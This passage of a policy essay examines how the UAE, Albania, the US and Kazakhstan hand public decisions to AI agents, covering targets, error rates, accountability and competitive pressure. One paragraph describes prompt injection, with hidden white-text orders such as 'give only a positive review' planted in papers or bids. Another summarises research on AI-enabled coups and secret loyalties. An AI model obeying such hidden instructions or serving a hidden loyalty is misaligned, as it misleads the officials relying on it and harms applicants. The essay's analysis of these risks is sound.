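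The shared FedAI platform has a single point of access, which helps oversight because the government could record there what every agent did and how often an official overruled it. Ministries will also share software, which saves money but can spread one ministry's mistake to the others.

### What the 50 percent counts

The government has described the target differently from month to month.

| 2026 | Half of what | Will move to | Source |
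|---|---|---|---|
| April | Sectors, services and operations | "Autonomous" agentic AI models | Dubai Media Office |
| May | Federal services and operations | Agentic AI systems and operating models | Dubai Media Office |
| August | Operations, services and tasks | Models driven by agentic AI | ANI |
| November | Operations, services and procedures | Models "supported by" agentic AI | WAM |

The change from "autonomous" to "supported by" suggests a more cautious plan, but it may only reflect different translators. The Arabic terms vary too. Emarat Al Youm's phrase means "assistant AI", while Al Bayan's means "self-executing AI". Deputy minister Huda Al Hashimi spoke of "assistive artificial intelligence" in WAM's *UAE becomes first country to lead global dialogue on Global Principles* (2026), an English text about using agents for strategy.

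The choice of unit makes a large difference. In a ministry with 100 services, ten might receive 80 percent of all applications. If agents take over those ten, they handle 80 percent of applications but only 10 percent of services. If agents instead take over the 50 least used services, the ministry meets the target for services, but those 50 receive at most about 11 percent of applications. If any task with AI in it counts, the ministry can reach 100 percent by having an agent write the confirmation message for every service, even though officials still decide every case.

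Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, thinks the target is achievable if it covers services that AI assists or enables, particularly simple ones with many users. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, he said that problems of trust, governance and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC said that computing power was largely in place and that redesigning policies and procedures would be the hardest part. He expected the redesign to take several years in a federal government, which would make a two-year deadline hard to meet.

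Roushdy is probably right about which version is achievable. Ministers have strong reasons to use a broad definition, since the government will judge them by speed of adoption and their own teams choose the indicators. The deadline is also becoming less clear. Two years from the first announcement is April 2028, but in late November Sheikh Hamdan still said "within two years", according to Gokulan.

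Official statements about who decides are also hard to reconcile. In 2025 the Cabinet's secretariat called AI a supporting tool. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed wrote that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. In August the stated principle was that humans lead. In November FedAI was supposed to manage government processes "with little human intervention", according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). These statements can all be true if people set the goals and rules and agents handle individual cases, though someone refused a permit by an agent would not feel that a human had led the decision.

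### Agents in use and Abu Dhabi's own goal

The government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials on 20 May 2026. Khaleej Times headlined its report *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026), but the official descriptions of the agents in WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) are much more modest.

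The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the customer service agent finds information for staff who answer the public, and the technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. All of this could be ordinary assistance. The tax auditing agent is more important because it checks data and reviews taxes. If auditors used its output to decide whom to investigate, it would be screening taxpayers much as DOGE's script screened contracts, but it is unclear from the description whether they do.

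Al Gergawi said at the retreat that his ministry also had about 140 AI assistants on a platform called GovAI, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). He compared an agent to an extra team member who does the tasks you assign, and said that AI doesn't replace people. The number of assistants is a poor measure of their influence, since one employee might use five of them to sort email. Neither he nor the launch announcement gave the number of cases agents had handled or how often staff had rejected their work, so outsiders can't tell whether a decision has been delegated.

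Mira, an assistant that will let people use federal services by asking in their own words, is due in March 2027. Its role sounds like Diella's original job on the e-Albania portal, though officials call Mira an agent. The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to it.

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, separately aims to become the world's first "fully AI-native government by 2027", according to WAM's *In presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs* (2026). This goal covers the emirate's own government, while the 50 percent target covers federal bodies. "AI-native" is even harder to measure than the 50 percent target. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs the emirate's AI council, described the aim as a government with AI "at the core of its operations", which could mean anything from giving every employee a chatbot to having agents decide most applications.

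### An agent that renews a trade licence

In her November speech, Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes applications and issues trade licences, which businesses need to operate. The emirates and their free zones issue these licences, so such an agent would not normally count toward the federal target, but many federal permits involve similar work.

The table divides a simplified renewal into ten steps. It describes an invented agent, not a system in use.

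| Step | What the agent does | Legal effect | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and opens a case | None | The owner corrects a misunderstanding |
| 2 | Confirms the owner's identity | None | Staff handle failed checks |
| 3 | Finds the current licence and company record | None | Staff resolve doubtful matches |
| 4 | Checks the lease and other documents | None yet | An official reads unclear documents |
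| 5 | Looks up fines and violations | None yet | The owner disputes an entry |
| 6 | Checks whether other approvals are in place | None yet | The other authority confirms |
| 7 | Approves or refuses the renewal | Decides the owner's right to trade | An official confirms the decision first |
| 8 | Calculates and charges the fee | Creates a debt | The owner disputes the amount |
| 9 | Issues the licence and updates the register | Makes the renewal official | An official stops it before release |
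| 10 | Notifies the owner | May start the time limit for an objection | The owner objects |

If the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes all ten steps without an error in about 82 percent of cases (0.98^10). Out of 10,000 renewals, about 1,830 would contain at least one mistake. For 99 percent of renewals to be free of errors, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time.

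The real result could be better or worse. Ordinary software can charge a fixed fee almost perfectly. Errors also tend to cluster, and if the difficult cases go wrong at several steps, more than 82 percent of renewals will be free of errors but the rest will have more errors each. Clustering can also be unfair. An Arabic name can have several English spellings, so an agent that matches names badly at step 3 might fail the same people every year. Ranjan raised a similar concern when he called for continued checks for bias in the UAE's multilingual population.

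When errors are caught matters as much as how many there are. About 1,140 of the 10,000 cases would reach step 7 with an error from one of the first six steps, but until then nothing needs to be undone. After step 9, a bank or landlord may already have relied on the register. Step 7 is therefore the right time for an official to confirm each decision, though at three minutes per case, 10,000 confirmations would take 500 hours. In three minutes, the official could check that the lease is valid, but probably not that the agent found the right company.

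Having people review only the refusals would take less staff time. If the agent refuses 500 renewals and an official spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 125 hours. These reviews protect owners from losing their businesses by mistake, but they don't catch wrongful approvals, such as a restaurant that keeps its licence despite a serious safety violation. The office would therefore also need to check a random sample of approvals.

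Al Hammadi said that an applicant in such a case should receive fair treatment, know who is responsible and be able to object to a wrong or biased decision. These are sensible protections, but an objection comes only after the decision, and an applicant who wrongly receives a licence has little reason to object. According to WAM's English account of the speech, *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), decision-making remains "in human hands". That is hard to reconcile with her example, because the agent makes the decision if it issues the licence without an official approving it first.

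Even then, the agent may not have taken over much discretion. If the law requires renewal whenever the lease is valid and the fines are paid, the agent is mostly applying a fixed rule. It would exercise real judgment if it decided whether a shop's new activity still fits its old licence. If the government chose simple services, agents could therefore run half of all services without people and still make few real judgments. A much smaller share of harder services could give them a lot of power.

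### Speed without outside checks

The UAE can carry out a plan like this faster than most countries. The prime minister can give every ministry the same deadline, and the Cabinet can change rules that get in the way. No elected parliament can block the necessary laws. The country also has working digital services to build on, including UAE Pass, a national system for proving identity online.

The same concentration of power makes the results hard to verify. In the United States, much of what is known about DOGE's screening came from courts and reporters, while opposition lawmakers pressed for more. In the UAE, the FNC can question ministers but can't block the project. WAM reported that ministers discussed FNC recommendations in July and October, but these covered subjects such as health insurance, the Arabic language and birth rates, not AI.

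Journalists in the UAE also take a serious risk if they contradict the government. A 2021 federal law makes it a crime to spread false or misleading information online that conflicts with official sources. Reporters Without Borders ranks the country near the bottom of its press freedom index. A reporter who heard that the tax agent was accusing innocent firms would need documents, a source willing to leak them and an editor willing to publish. Coverage from outside the country has not made up for these limits. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* mentions the risks to accountability and data security but gives no independent evidence of how well the agents work.

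Limited press freedom may affect the lawmaking system too. Al Hammadi wants it to learn from comments on social media, but people who fear punishment won't post their strongest criticism. The model's output could then indicate that the public is content with a law that many people dislike.

Oversight within the government is not independent either. In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, whose duties include setting AI standards and making sure federal bodies comply. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, chairs the authority, and it reports to the Cabinet, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. Al Olama also promotes the project, and has warned that governments slow to adopt agents face a "widening capability gap". The UAE has no general AI law that would assign oversight to an outside body.

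The UAE's leaders have good reasons to want accurate reports, since failing services would annoy residents and discourage investors. But the government judges ministers by how fast they adopt agents, which gives them a reason to report success. Leaders may learn about problems late, because there is no opposition party or critical newspaper to raise them first.

Users may provide the earliest independent evidence. Once Mira opens in March 2027, a resident who asks about a visa can compare its answer with the published rules, and companies will notice if permits arrive faster or contain more mistakes. Neither residents nor companies will be able to tell whether an official read their file before the government refused a permit.

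## Does AI remove discretion or move it?

A UAE resident who never learns whether an official read her file has lost something only if the official's judgment was worth having. All three governments justified their plans partly by complaining about that judgment. Rama blamed corruption, the UAE's Cabinet wanted to end delays, and the Trump administration said that a bloated bureaucracy obstructed an elected president. None of them set out the whole argument for AI, but it goes roughly like this:

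1. Officials often use their discretion badly, because they take bribes, work slowly or follow their own politics.
2. An AI system has no relatives, bank account or party, so it has no interests of its own to serve.
3. A decision handed to an AI system is therefore free of those faults.

### The case for an incorruptible system

The argument can hold even if the AI makes some mistakes, because it may still treat people better than an official who sells permits. An agency can also test the AI on old cases, which it can hardly do with a corrupt official.

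Electronic systems that follow fixed rules have a fairly good record. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied public works in India and Indonesia, where different regions moved their tenders online at different times. Firms could then get the documents without visiting an official who might turn them away. Road quality improved in India, and projects in Indonesia finished with less delay. Winners more often came from outside the region, which suggests that better firms were able to enter. The study found no evidence that governments paid lower prices.

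Software has also improved decisions about individuals. The Dutch paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) cites research on large agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply legal rules step by step) fully supported the work. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily for the rest.

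These results support a narrower claim than Rama's. The tender portals published documents and received bids, and the expert systems applied rules that people had already written. Both gave officials fewer chances to bend the rules. Choosing the better of two hospital designs is a different kind of task, and a good record on the simpler tasks is weak evidence of how well AI would do it.

The complaint about officials is also only partly right. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Giving the officers more freedom from the people who monitored their spending cut the prices they paid by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality, so the controls against misuse of discretion had cost more than the discretion itself. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals.

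### From clerks to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis trace what happened to discretion as Dutch agencies computerized. They start with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with citizens and have real room to decide what those citizens get. Such officials once awarded student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide that he could pay for his own education.

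Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, and the computer decided without them unless a student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the last stage, a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, and the remaining staff build the software, manage the process or handle questions and complaints.

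Clerks no longer look out of the window for a student's car, but somebody still has to turn the law into software and define every vague term. These choices can determine who gets money, just as the clerks' choices did. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Discretion had moved from the many clerks who decided individual cases to a few designers whose choices affected every case.

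Some useful discretion disappeared. Until 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Once cameras and a central computer took over enforcement, the law no longer allowed a reduction. Alan Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes a similar problem with automated enforcement in the United States. Congress set harsh penalties expecting officials to ignore minor violations, so a system that caught every violation would punish people more than Congress intended.

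### When a prompt replaces code

Bovens and Zouridis thought automation suited laws with an "if/then" structure much better than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. Language models weaken this limit because they answer even vague questions. A programmer can't write ordinary code to reject grants related to DEI until somebody defines DEI, but Fox could leave the definition to ChatGPT. Some of the discretion therefore didn't move to any official. OpenAI's staff influenced the answer when they trained the model, though presumably none of them had considered what DEI should mean for a humanities grant.

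A prompt is also much quicker to change. The Dutch agency took about 20 years to automate its grant decisions, and parliament passed a law during that time. One person can add the words "at all" to a prompt in seconds and change the results of a thousand cases without a lawyer or legislator knowing.

Publishing a prompt also helps the public less than publishing a decision tree. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to put their decision trees online so that citizens could check their own cases, and anyone can follow a tree to its result. Someone who reads a prompt can see whether it is slanted or vague, but to predict her own result she would have to run the same model on the same documents, and the answer might still differ between runs.

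Unlike the older software, a language model can read a letter about a missing traffic sign, even if the form has no box for that information. If the instruction allows for exceptions, the model could restore some of the flexibility that Dutch drivers lost. Bovens and Zouridis's account holds for language models, except that the person who writes the instruction may leave much of the decision to the model's training and to chance.

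### Who gains the discretion

Whoever writes the instruction gains the most obvious power, but others gain some too. Whoever supplies the data can help a firm in every tender by leaving late deliveries out of its record. Whoever picks the cases can send small contracts to the AI system and award the valuable ones to friends. A minister who can switch the system off before an inconvenient award can get his way even if the system is impartial in every case it handles.

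At the humanities endowment, Fox had most of these powers himself, since he wrote the question, picked the grants and supplied the descriptions. In a larger agency, several people would share them and might not know what the others had done.

All of these people have interests, and the software's output can serve those interests even if the software has none of its own. The decision may therefore still have human faults.

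Moving discretion to fewer people also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 100 officials each handle an equal share of permit applications, and each one's approval rate typically differs from the right rate by 10 percentage points, some too strict and some too lenient. If their leanings are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the overall approval rate will typically be off by about one point (10 divided by the square root of 100). If a single system with a lean of the same typical size handles every application, the overall rate will typically be off by about 10 points. That would be fairer in one respect, because outcomes would no longer depend on which official an applicant got. But an error would affect every applicant, and none of them could turn to a more lenient office.

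### Bias and manipulation by applicants

A model can favor some applicants without anyone intending it. Verfassungsblog warns that a system trained on skewed data could reproduce the problems Albania's reforms are meant to correct. If firms with political connections won most past tenders, a model trained on those awards might favor similar firms.

Models can also favor text that resembles their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that language models comparing résumés tended to prefer versions they had written themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. In a tender, this bias would favor a firm that guessed which model the state was using and wrote its bid with it. Albanian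 firms could reasonably guess an OpenAI model, since Diella runs on OpenAI's models.

An applicant can also manipulate a model by hiding an instruction in a document, a technique called prompt injection. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, such as an order to give only a positive review. Some were in white text or tiny type, so a person would miss them but a model would still receive them. A bidder could do the same in a technical offer. An agency can remove hidden text before giving the file to the model, and developers train models to ignore such instructions, but neither defense is fully reliable.

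None of this makes a language model worse than a bribed official. Hidden text may even be easier to prove than a bribe, because it stays in the file. But a bidder can try prompt injection alone and remotely, while a bribe needs an insider willing to take it.

### Acting without officials' cooperation

One benefit of relying on many officials is that some of them may refuse to take part in an abuse of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this has limited people who try to seize power, because they have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders and can fail if enough of them refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do that work instead. Leaders might make AI systems loyal to them personally, someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that others use, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable models. The argument is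 about systems far more capable than anything DOGE used in 2025.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe a milder version without a coup. American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and may face prosecution under a later president if they break it. Some have also exposed abuses, such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. AI agents have none of these incentives by default, and developers will build them to protect government secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI hasn't yet transformed the executive branch.

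Rozenshtein thinks the main limit on presidents has been practical. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom don't know what he wants or quietly resist it. A model trained on his speeches, orders and posts could estimate his view of a wetlands permit he had never heard of, and officials might have to check their decisions against the model before acting. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of the model's answers so that he could correct them.

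Rozenshtein presents DOGE as an early example. In his lecture he said that DOGE had used AI to judge whether employees' work was "mission critical", but the public evidence supports only a plan to do so. He was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the former Justice Department official Jack Goldsmith, and said he didn't know how far DOGE had got. Goldsmith saw the resemblance mainly in DOGE's organization as a White House body that went into agencies, extracted information and bypassed the usual chain of command, though with many people involved.

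The humanities grants fit this reading best, since two DOGE employees canceled them over the chairman's objections. But the employees' power came from political backing and control of the cancellation letters, and ChatGPT added little to it.

Goldsmith also doubts that the government is competent enough to build a working model of the president's wishes in the next three to five years. Trump's preferences change, and discussion among officials brings up facts the president didn't know. Rozenshtein agrees that total control is unlikely in that time, but thinks some routine decisions would be easy to centralize. An agency could run every asylum application through a scoring model, and whoever controlled the model could adjust it to approve almost nobody or almost everybody. This is the more realistic danger because it needs only ordinary software and one person with access to the settings.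 By contrast, an order telling hundreds of asylum officers to refuse nearly everyone would probably reach the press within a day.

### What elected leaders are entitled to

Supporters of presidential power would regard much of this as democracy working properly. As Goldsmith told Rozenshtein, "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't." In their view, voters choose a program, and an official has no mandate to delay it because he dislikes it.

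The Supreme Court has strengthened this position. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the decision gave the president a power even the English Crown never had. The case was about firing people rather than AI, but if officials only exercise the president's power, it is harder to object when software helps him direct that power.

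Rozenshtein answers that the public's will is more complicated than the result of one election. He thinks a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may express it better, and that policy could otherwise swing violently every four years. He also asks people to imagine the same tool in their opponents' hands. Goldsmith replies that an elected president whose AI obeys the law is not a dictator. Rozenshtein accepts the logic but says nobody is sure how to build an AI system that reliably refuses unlawful actions, or whether Congress could or would require one.

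Officials who refuse an unlawful order defend what elected legislators decided, while those who stall a lawful policy obstruct it. Software that refused only unlawful orders would satisfy most people on both sides. But lawyers often disagree about what is lawful, and McMahon needed more than a year and thousands of documents to settle that question for the humanities grants.

The democratic argument also depends on the instruction expressing the elected leader's policy. Lavingia wrote the prompt for the veterans' contracts, and Fox wrote the question about DEI. The public record doesn't show that Trump or any Senate-confirmed official approved the wording of either. Neither man had a better mandate than the civil servants whose judgment he replaced. AI can strengthen democratic control only if someone with a mandate reads the prompt and takes responsibility for it. Rama could do this in Albania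 because he leads an elected majority. The argument has little force in the UAE, where voters don't choose the government.

### Who has to answer for a decision

A court can ask an official to explain her decision, and her superiors can dismiss her. Switching off a language model is not a punishment, so people have to answer for its output. Whoever has formal authority must give reasons, which is why McMahon held the government responsible for what ChatGPT had produced.

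Naming one person at the top is not enough. Albania's decree makes Rama responsible for Diella, but he could hardly explain the scoring of thousands of bids. Verfassungsblog recommends a law specifying who is legally and administratively responsible for each system's actions. The law would also require the government to explain which values a system applies and whether they came from the state or a supplier such as Microsoft. Those named as responsible should include the person who approved the instruction, because otherwise the blame is likely to fall on the last employee who clicked "accept".

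Suing the government over its use of AI may be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI system could act before a court had time to block it, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which is difficult to win from the federal government. They ask whether Congress should create a right to damages for violations involving AI, and whether citizens have any way to discover that the government used AI. The humanities grantees found out only because a judge ordered the government to hand over its files.

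European law gives individuals more ways to challenge automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. That standard is close to the idea of an output that largely settles a decision, and it weakens the defense that a human nominally signed off. In 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Both rulings protect people rather than companies, so a construction firm that lost a tender would have to rely on procurement law.

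Explanations are only as good as the records behind them. The US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, suggests that Congress could fund an AI adviser for the president on condition that it keeps its prompts, outputs and logs. The same condition would make sense for agencies. To contest a decision properly, an affected person would need:

- the exact instruction, with earlier versions and the name of whoever approved each change
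- the model, its version and its settings
- everything the model received about the case
- the full output, including any repeated runs
- the rule for choosing which cases went to the model
- the reviewer's name, the time spent and any changes made

With these records, a rejected bidder could rerun its case with one fact changed. If adding a certificate turned the rejection into an acceptance, the firm would know what to dispute. If the same file passed on some runs and failed on others, the firm would have a strong complaint. Suppliers regularly retire old models, so the agency's contract would have to require the supplier to keep the model available until the appeal period ended.

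Records can show that a decision was wrong, but someone must also have the power to change it. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, which allow exceptions when a rule produces a plainly unjust result, and a guarantee that an official will look at a person's situation on request. Both give officials back some discretion, which they could misuse. An agency could limit that risk by publishing how often its staff make exceptions and why.

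## Does competition push governments to delegate?

Good records, appeals and staff who can reopen a case all cost money, and a government may not want to pay if it thinks a rival will do without them and pull ahead. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this kind of pressure part of a larger argument about "gradual disempowerment". They think people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power, and might never get it back. Applied to states, the argument has roughly four premises:

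1. AI makes administration cheaper and faster.
2. Governments that use it more gain over those that use it less.
3. Each government therefore hands over more decisions than its citizens would choose.
4. A state that needs fewer people to work, fight and pay taxes has less reason to heed them.

The third premise depends on the size of the gain in the second. Suppose two neighboring countries are deciding whether to let AI approve business permits without an official's check. The extra mistakes would do 3 units of harm to a country's own people, and going first would draw business worth 5 units from the neighbor. A country that goes first therefore gains 2 overall, and its neighbor loses 5. If both drop the check, the business stays where it was and each loses 3. Each country does better by dropping the check whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. But if the business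 is worth only 2, a country that goes first loses 1, so neither has a reason to start.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes labeled "very rough", calls for this kind of detail about how strong the pressure to compete is compared with leaders' reasons to keep control.

### How much faster AI makes administration

The most specific claim comes from Abu Dhabi. Its food safety authority has made thousands of policy documents on food imports readable by AI, which checks applications against them. Faisal Al Hawi, an official in the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, said that some complex cases now take minutes instead of a few days to a week, according to The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). He gave no figures for the average case or for mistakes. The claim is still plausible, and a week's delay would matter to someone importing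 fresh fruit.

Al Hawi also said that "judgment and decisions" remain with people. If so, Abu Dhabi got the speed by using AI to assist officials, without delegating anything to it. Suppose a case that took five days now takes 20 minutes, including 15 for an official's review. Dropping the review would save the importer 15 minutes, which is unlikely to make anyone change ports. The saving would matter more to the authority's budget, since 15 minutes on each of 100,000 cases comes to 25,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs. Once AI is assisting officials, the pressure to stop checking its work probably comes more from staff costs than from competition with other countries.

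The American evidence that AI makes administration cheaper is mixed. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that some AI and automation tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave incorrect information and slowed work down. That month the department awarded the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion to build AI into its work, so AI would have to save the department a lot of money before administration became cheaper.

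### Rivals and audiences

Only the UAE openly presents its program as a contest with other governments. Omar Al Olama, its AI minister, said that early adopters of AI agents were likely to lead global indexes of governance and competitiveness, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. An editorial in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described the training of federal staff as "another head start in the race". Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, said AI would also help the country reach its target of a 3 trillion dirham economy by 2031, WAM reported.

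A place in an index is a weak form of the gain that premise 2 requires. Stronger support would be evidence that firms, money or skilled people move to governments that use AI more. The UAE's first four federal agents date from May 2026, so there has been little time for such moves. It will also be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the UAE's low taxes and good airports.

Albania's main foreign audience is the European Union, which it wants to join. The EU's Institute for Security Studies called Diella's appointment an attempt to showcase "EU-minded modernity" and its purpose "largely symbolic and image-driven" (EUISS, 2025). It noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had praised Albania on a visit that October and presented AI as a way to bring the region into the EU's single market. But the institute recommended that a person always sign off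 on AI used in public procurement, and warned that relying on American suppliers could complicate Albania's accession. Trying to impress the EU could therefore lead to less delegation, because the EU rewards a country for adopting AI but penalizes it for removing the official.

The Trump administration often describes the development of AI as a contest with China, but it justified DOGE's work to a domestic audience by pointing to waste and an unresponsive bureaucracy. For example, canceling the humanities endowment's grants more slowly would not have benefited any foreign rival.

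### The race to be first

Sheikh Mohammed said the UAE would have "the first government in the world" to use agents widely across its operations, according to Dubai Media Office. Abu Dhabi wants to be the first AI-native government, and Albania made headlines worldwide for having the first AI minister.

A country can be first with only a date and a category, and it can narrow the category until no other country fits. To win on results, it has to do better than others on the same measure, such as the share of permits decided correctly within a day. None of the three governments has published such a comparison. The closest is Al Gergawi's statement that the UAE leads the world in AI adoption, at more than 70 percent. That figure comes from Microsoft, which sells AI to the government, and it measures how widely people use AI rather than what they achieve with it.

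A government can claim to be first without delegating any decisions. It can quickly give a chatbot a title, but letting software award a contract takes years of work and may end in court. Competition to make the first announcement should therefore produce mostly symbolic delegation, and Albania fits this prediction well.

The UAE fits this pattern less well. According to The National, Abu Dhabi began working with OpenAI at the start of 2026, about ten months before the partnership was announced, and the food import pilot was already running by the time of the announcement. A public promise can also force officials to do work they would otherwise have postponed.

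### Kazakhstan's AI board member

The most striking apparent case of imitation came from Kazakhstan, whose sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns most of the country's big state companies. On 2 October 2025, three weeks after Rama presented Diella, the fund showed President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev an AI system called SKAI that had joined its board of directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described SKAI as the region's first independent digital director with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and has access to the board's decisions since 2008.

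At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 percent, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). That percentage can be calculated from the two totals in the same account, 411 billion and 721 billion tenge. The account also has the number of contracts rising from 414 to 7,227 while the number of suppliers fell slightly. That looks like a typing error or a change in what counts as a contract, but the account doesn't mention anyone asking about it, or any vote by SKAI.

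A vote by SKAI would rarely have mattered. After SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so it could have broken a 3–3 tie. The government elected another director on 20 December, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), a stock exchange notice, reported a board of "eight people", apparently including SKAI. With seven humans voting, SKAI could at most turn a 4–3 majority into a tie.

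The fund's own report also describes a more modest role for SKAI than the launch did. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four human independent directors, and SKAI as an ordinary member. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as the only shareholder, chooses the directors and approves the fund's strategy. In practice, SKAI seems to be an assistant that can look up figures and whose vote is so far symbolic.

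It is unclear how much of this Kazakhstan copied from Albania. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that there was "perhaps" a nod to the Albanian minister, but he put more weight on Tokayev's drive to reform the fund and digitalize the country. *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* (Khodjayev, 2025) reports that Kazakhstan wants to be a fully digital state by 2028. Companies had also given AI systems board roles before, according to Fergana News. A Hong Kong investment firm gave an algorithm a board vote in 2014, and an Abu Dhabi company appointed a non-voting AI observer in 2024. The fund had probably started building its system before Diella's promotion, since three weeks is a short time for that work, but the timing of the appointment and the title may owe something to Albania.

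More imitation may follow in the Gulf. Ranjan, the IDC analyst, told Computer Weekly that the UAE's neighbors would probably feel compelled to match it, because "agentic readiness" was replacing online services as the standard Gulf governments use to compare themselves. This is a forecast, and Ranjan didn't say whether they would match the UAE's results or its targets.

### Deadlines, prizes and suppliers

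Officials can feel strong pressure to adopt AI even without competition from other countries. The clearest example is the UAE, which judges ministers by how fast they adopt it. The National reports that the quality of implementation also counts, which is a sensible safeguard. But quality is harder to measure than speed because it requires data on error rates.

Other incentives also encourage delegation. At one UAE workshop, officials from 50 federal bodies began listing operations to convert to AI agents, with progress monitored over 90 days, according to Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs offers a prize of 1 million dirhams (about $270,000) for its three best agents, and the Presidential Court has its own award. No prize has been announced for showing that a service shouldn't use an agent. In the United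 States, DOGE's 30-day and four-week deadlines also encouraged delegation, and staff cuts left fewer people to check the output.

Suppliers add to the pressure. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration announced that OpenAI would offer federal agencies ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and that Google would offer Gemini for 47 cents. At those prices, an agency has little reason to ask whether it needs the tool. After a year, staff may have built their work around it, and the supplier can charge more. In the UAE, nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, are helping to train federal employees to use AI agents, according to Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. These companies know the technology well, but they have little reason to teach officials when not to use it.

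Suppliers want governments to use more AI, but not necessarily to let it decide things on its own. A Salesforce executive said the company's AI agents at the IRS, the US tax agency, would not make final decisions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Abu Dhabi that human control of AI should not be open to debate. A supplier earns money from an AI-written draft whether or not anybody reads it, and is less likely to be blamed if an official signs it.

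These internal pressures explain more of what happened in 2025 and 2026 than foreign competition does. Competition could still have contributed indirectly, if leaders set the deadlines because they feared falling behind other countries. Al Olama's speech suggests that this is partly true of the UAE.

### Have governments delegated more than people want?

The best evidence against premise 3 comes from the UAE. In October 2026, Al Olama said that the government had mapped its services and found that it could use some AI in about 70 percent of them. In the other 30 percent, the risk of a mistake was too high, "so we're not even looking at them", according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. A government that felt forced to delegate whatever the risk would be unlikely to exclude nearly a third of its services. Every federal AI agent must also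 connect to a central system that logs its actions, which both people and AI will audit.

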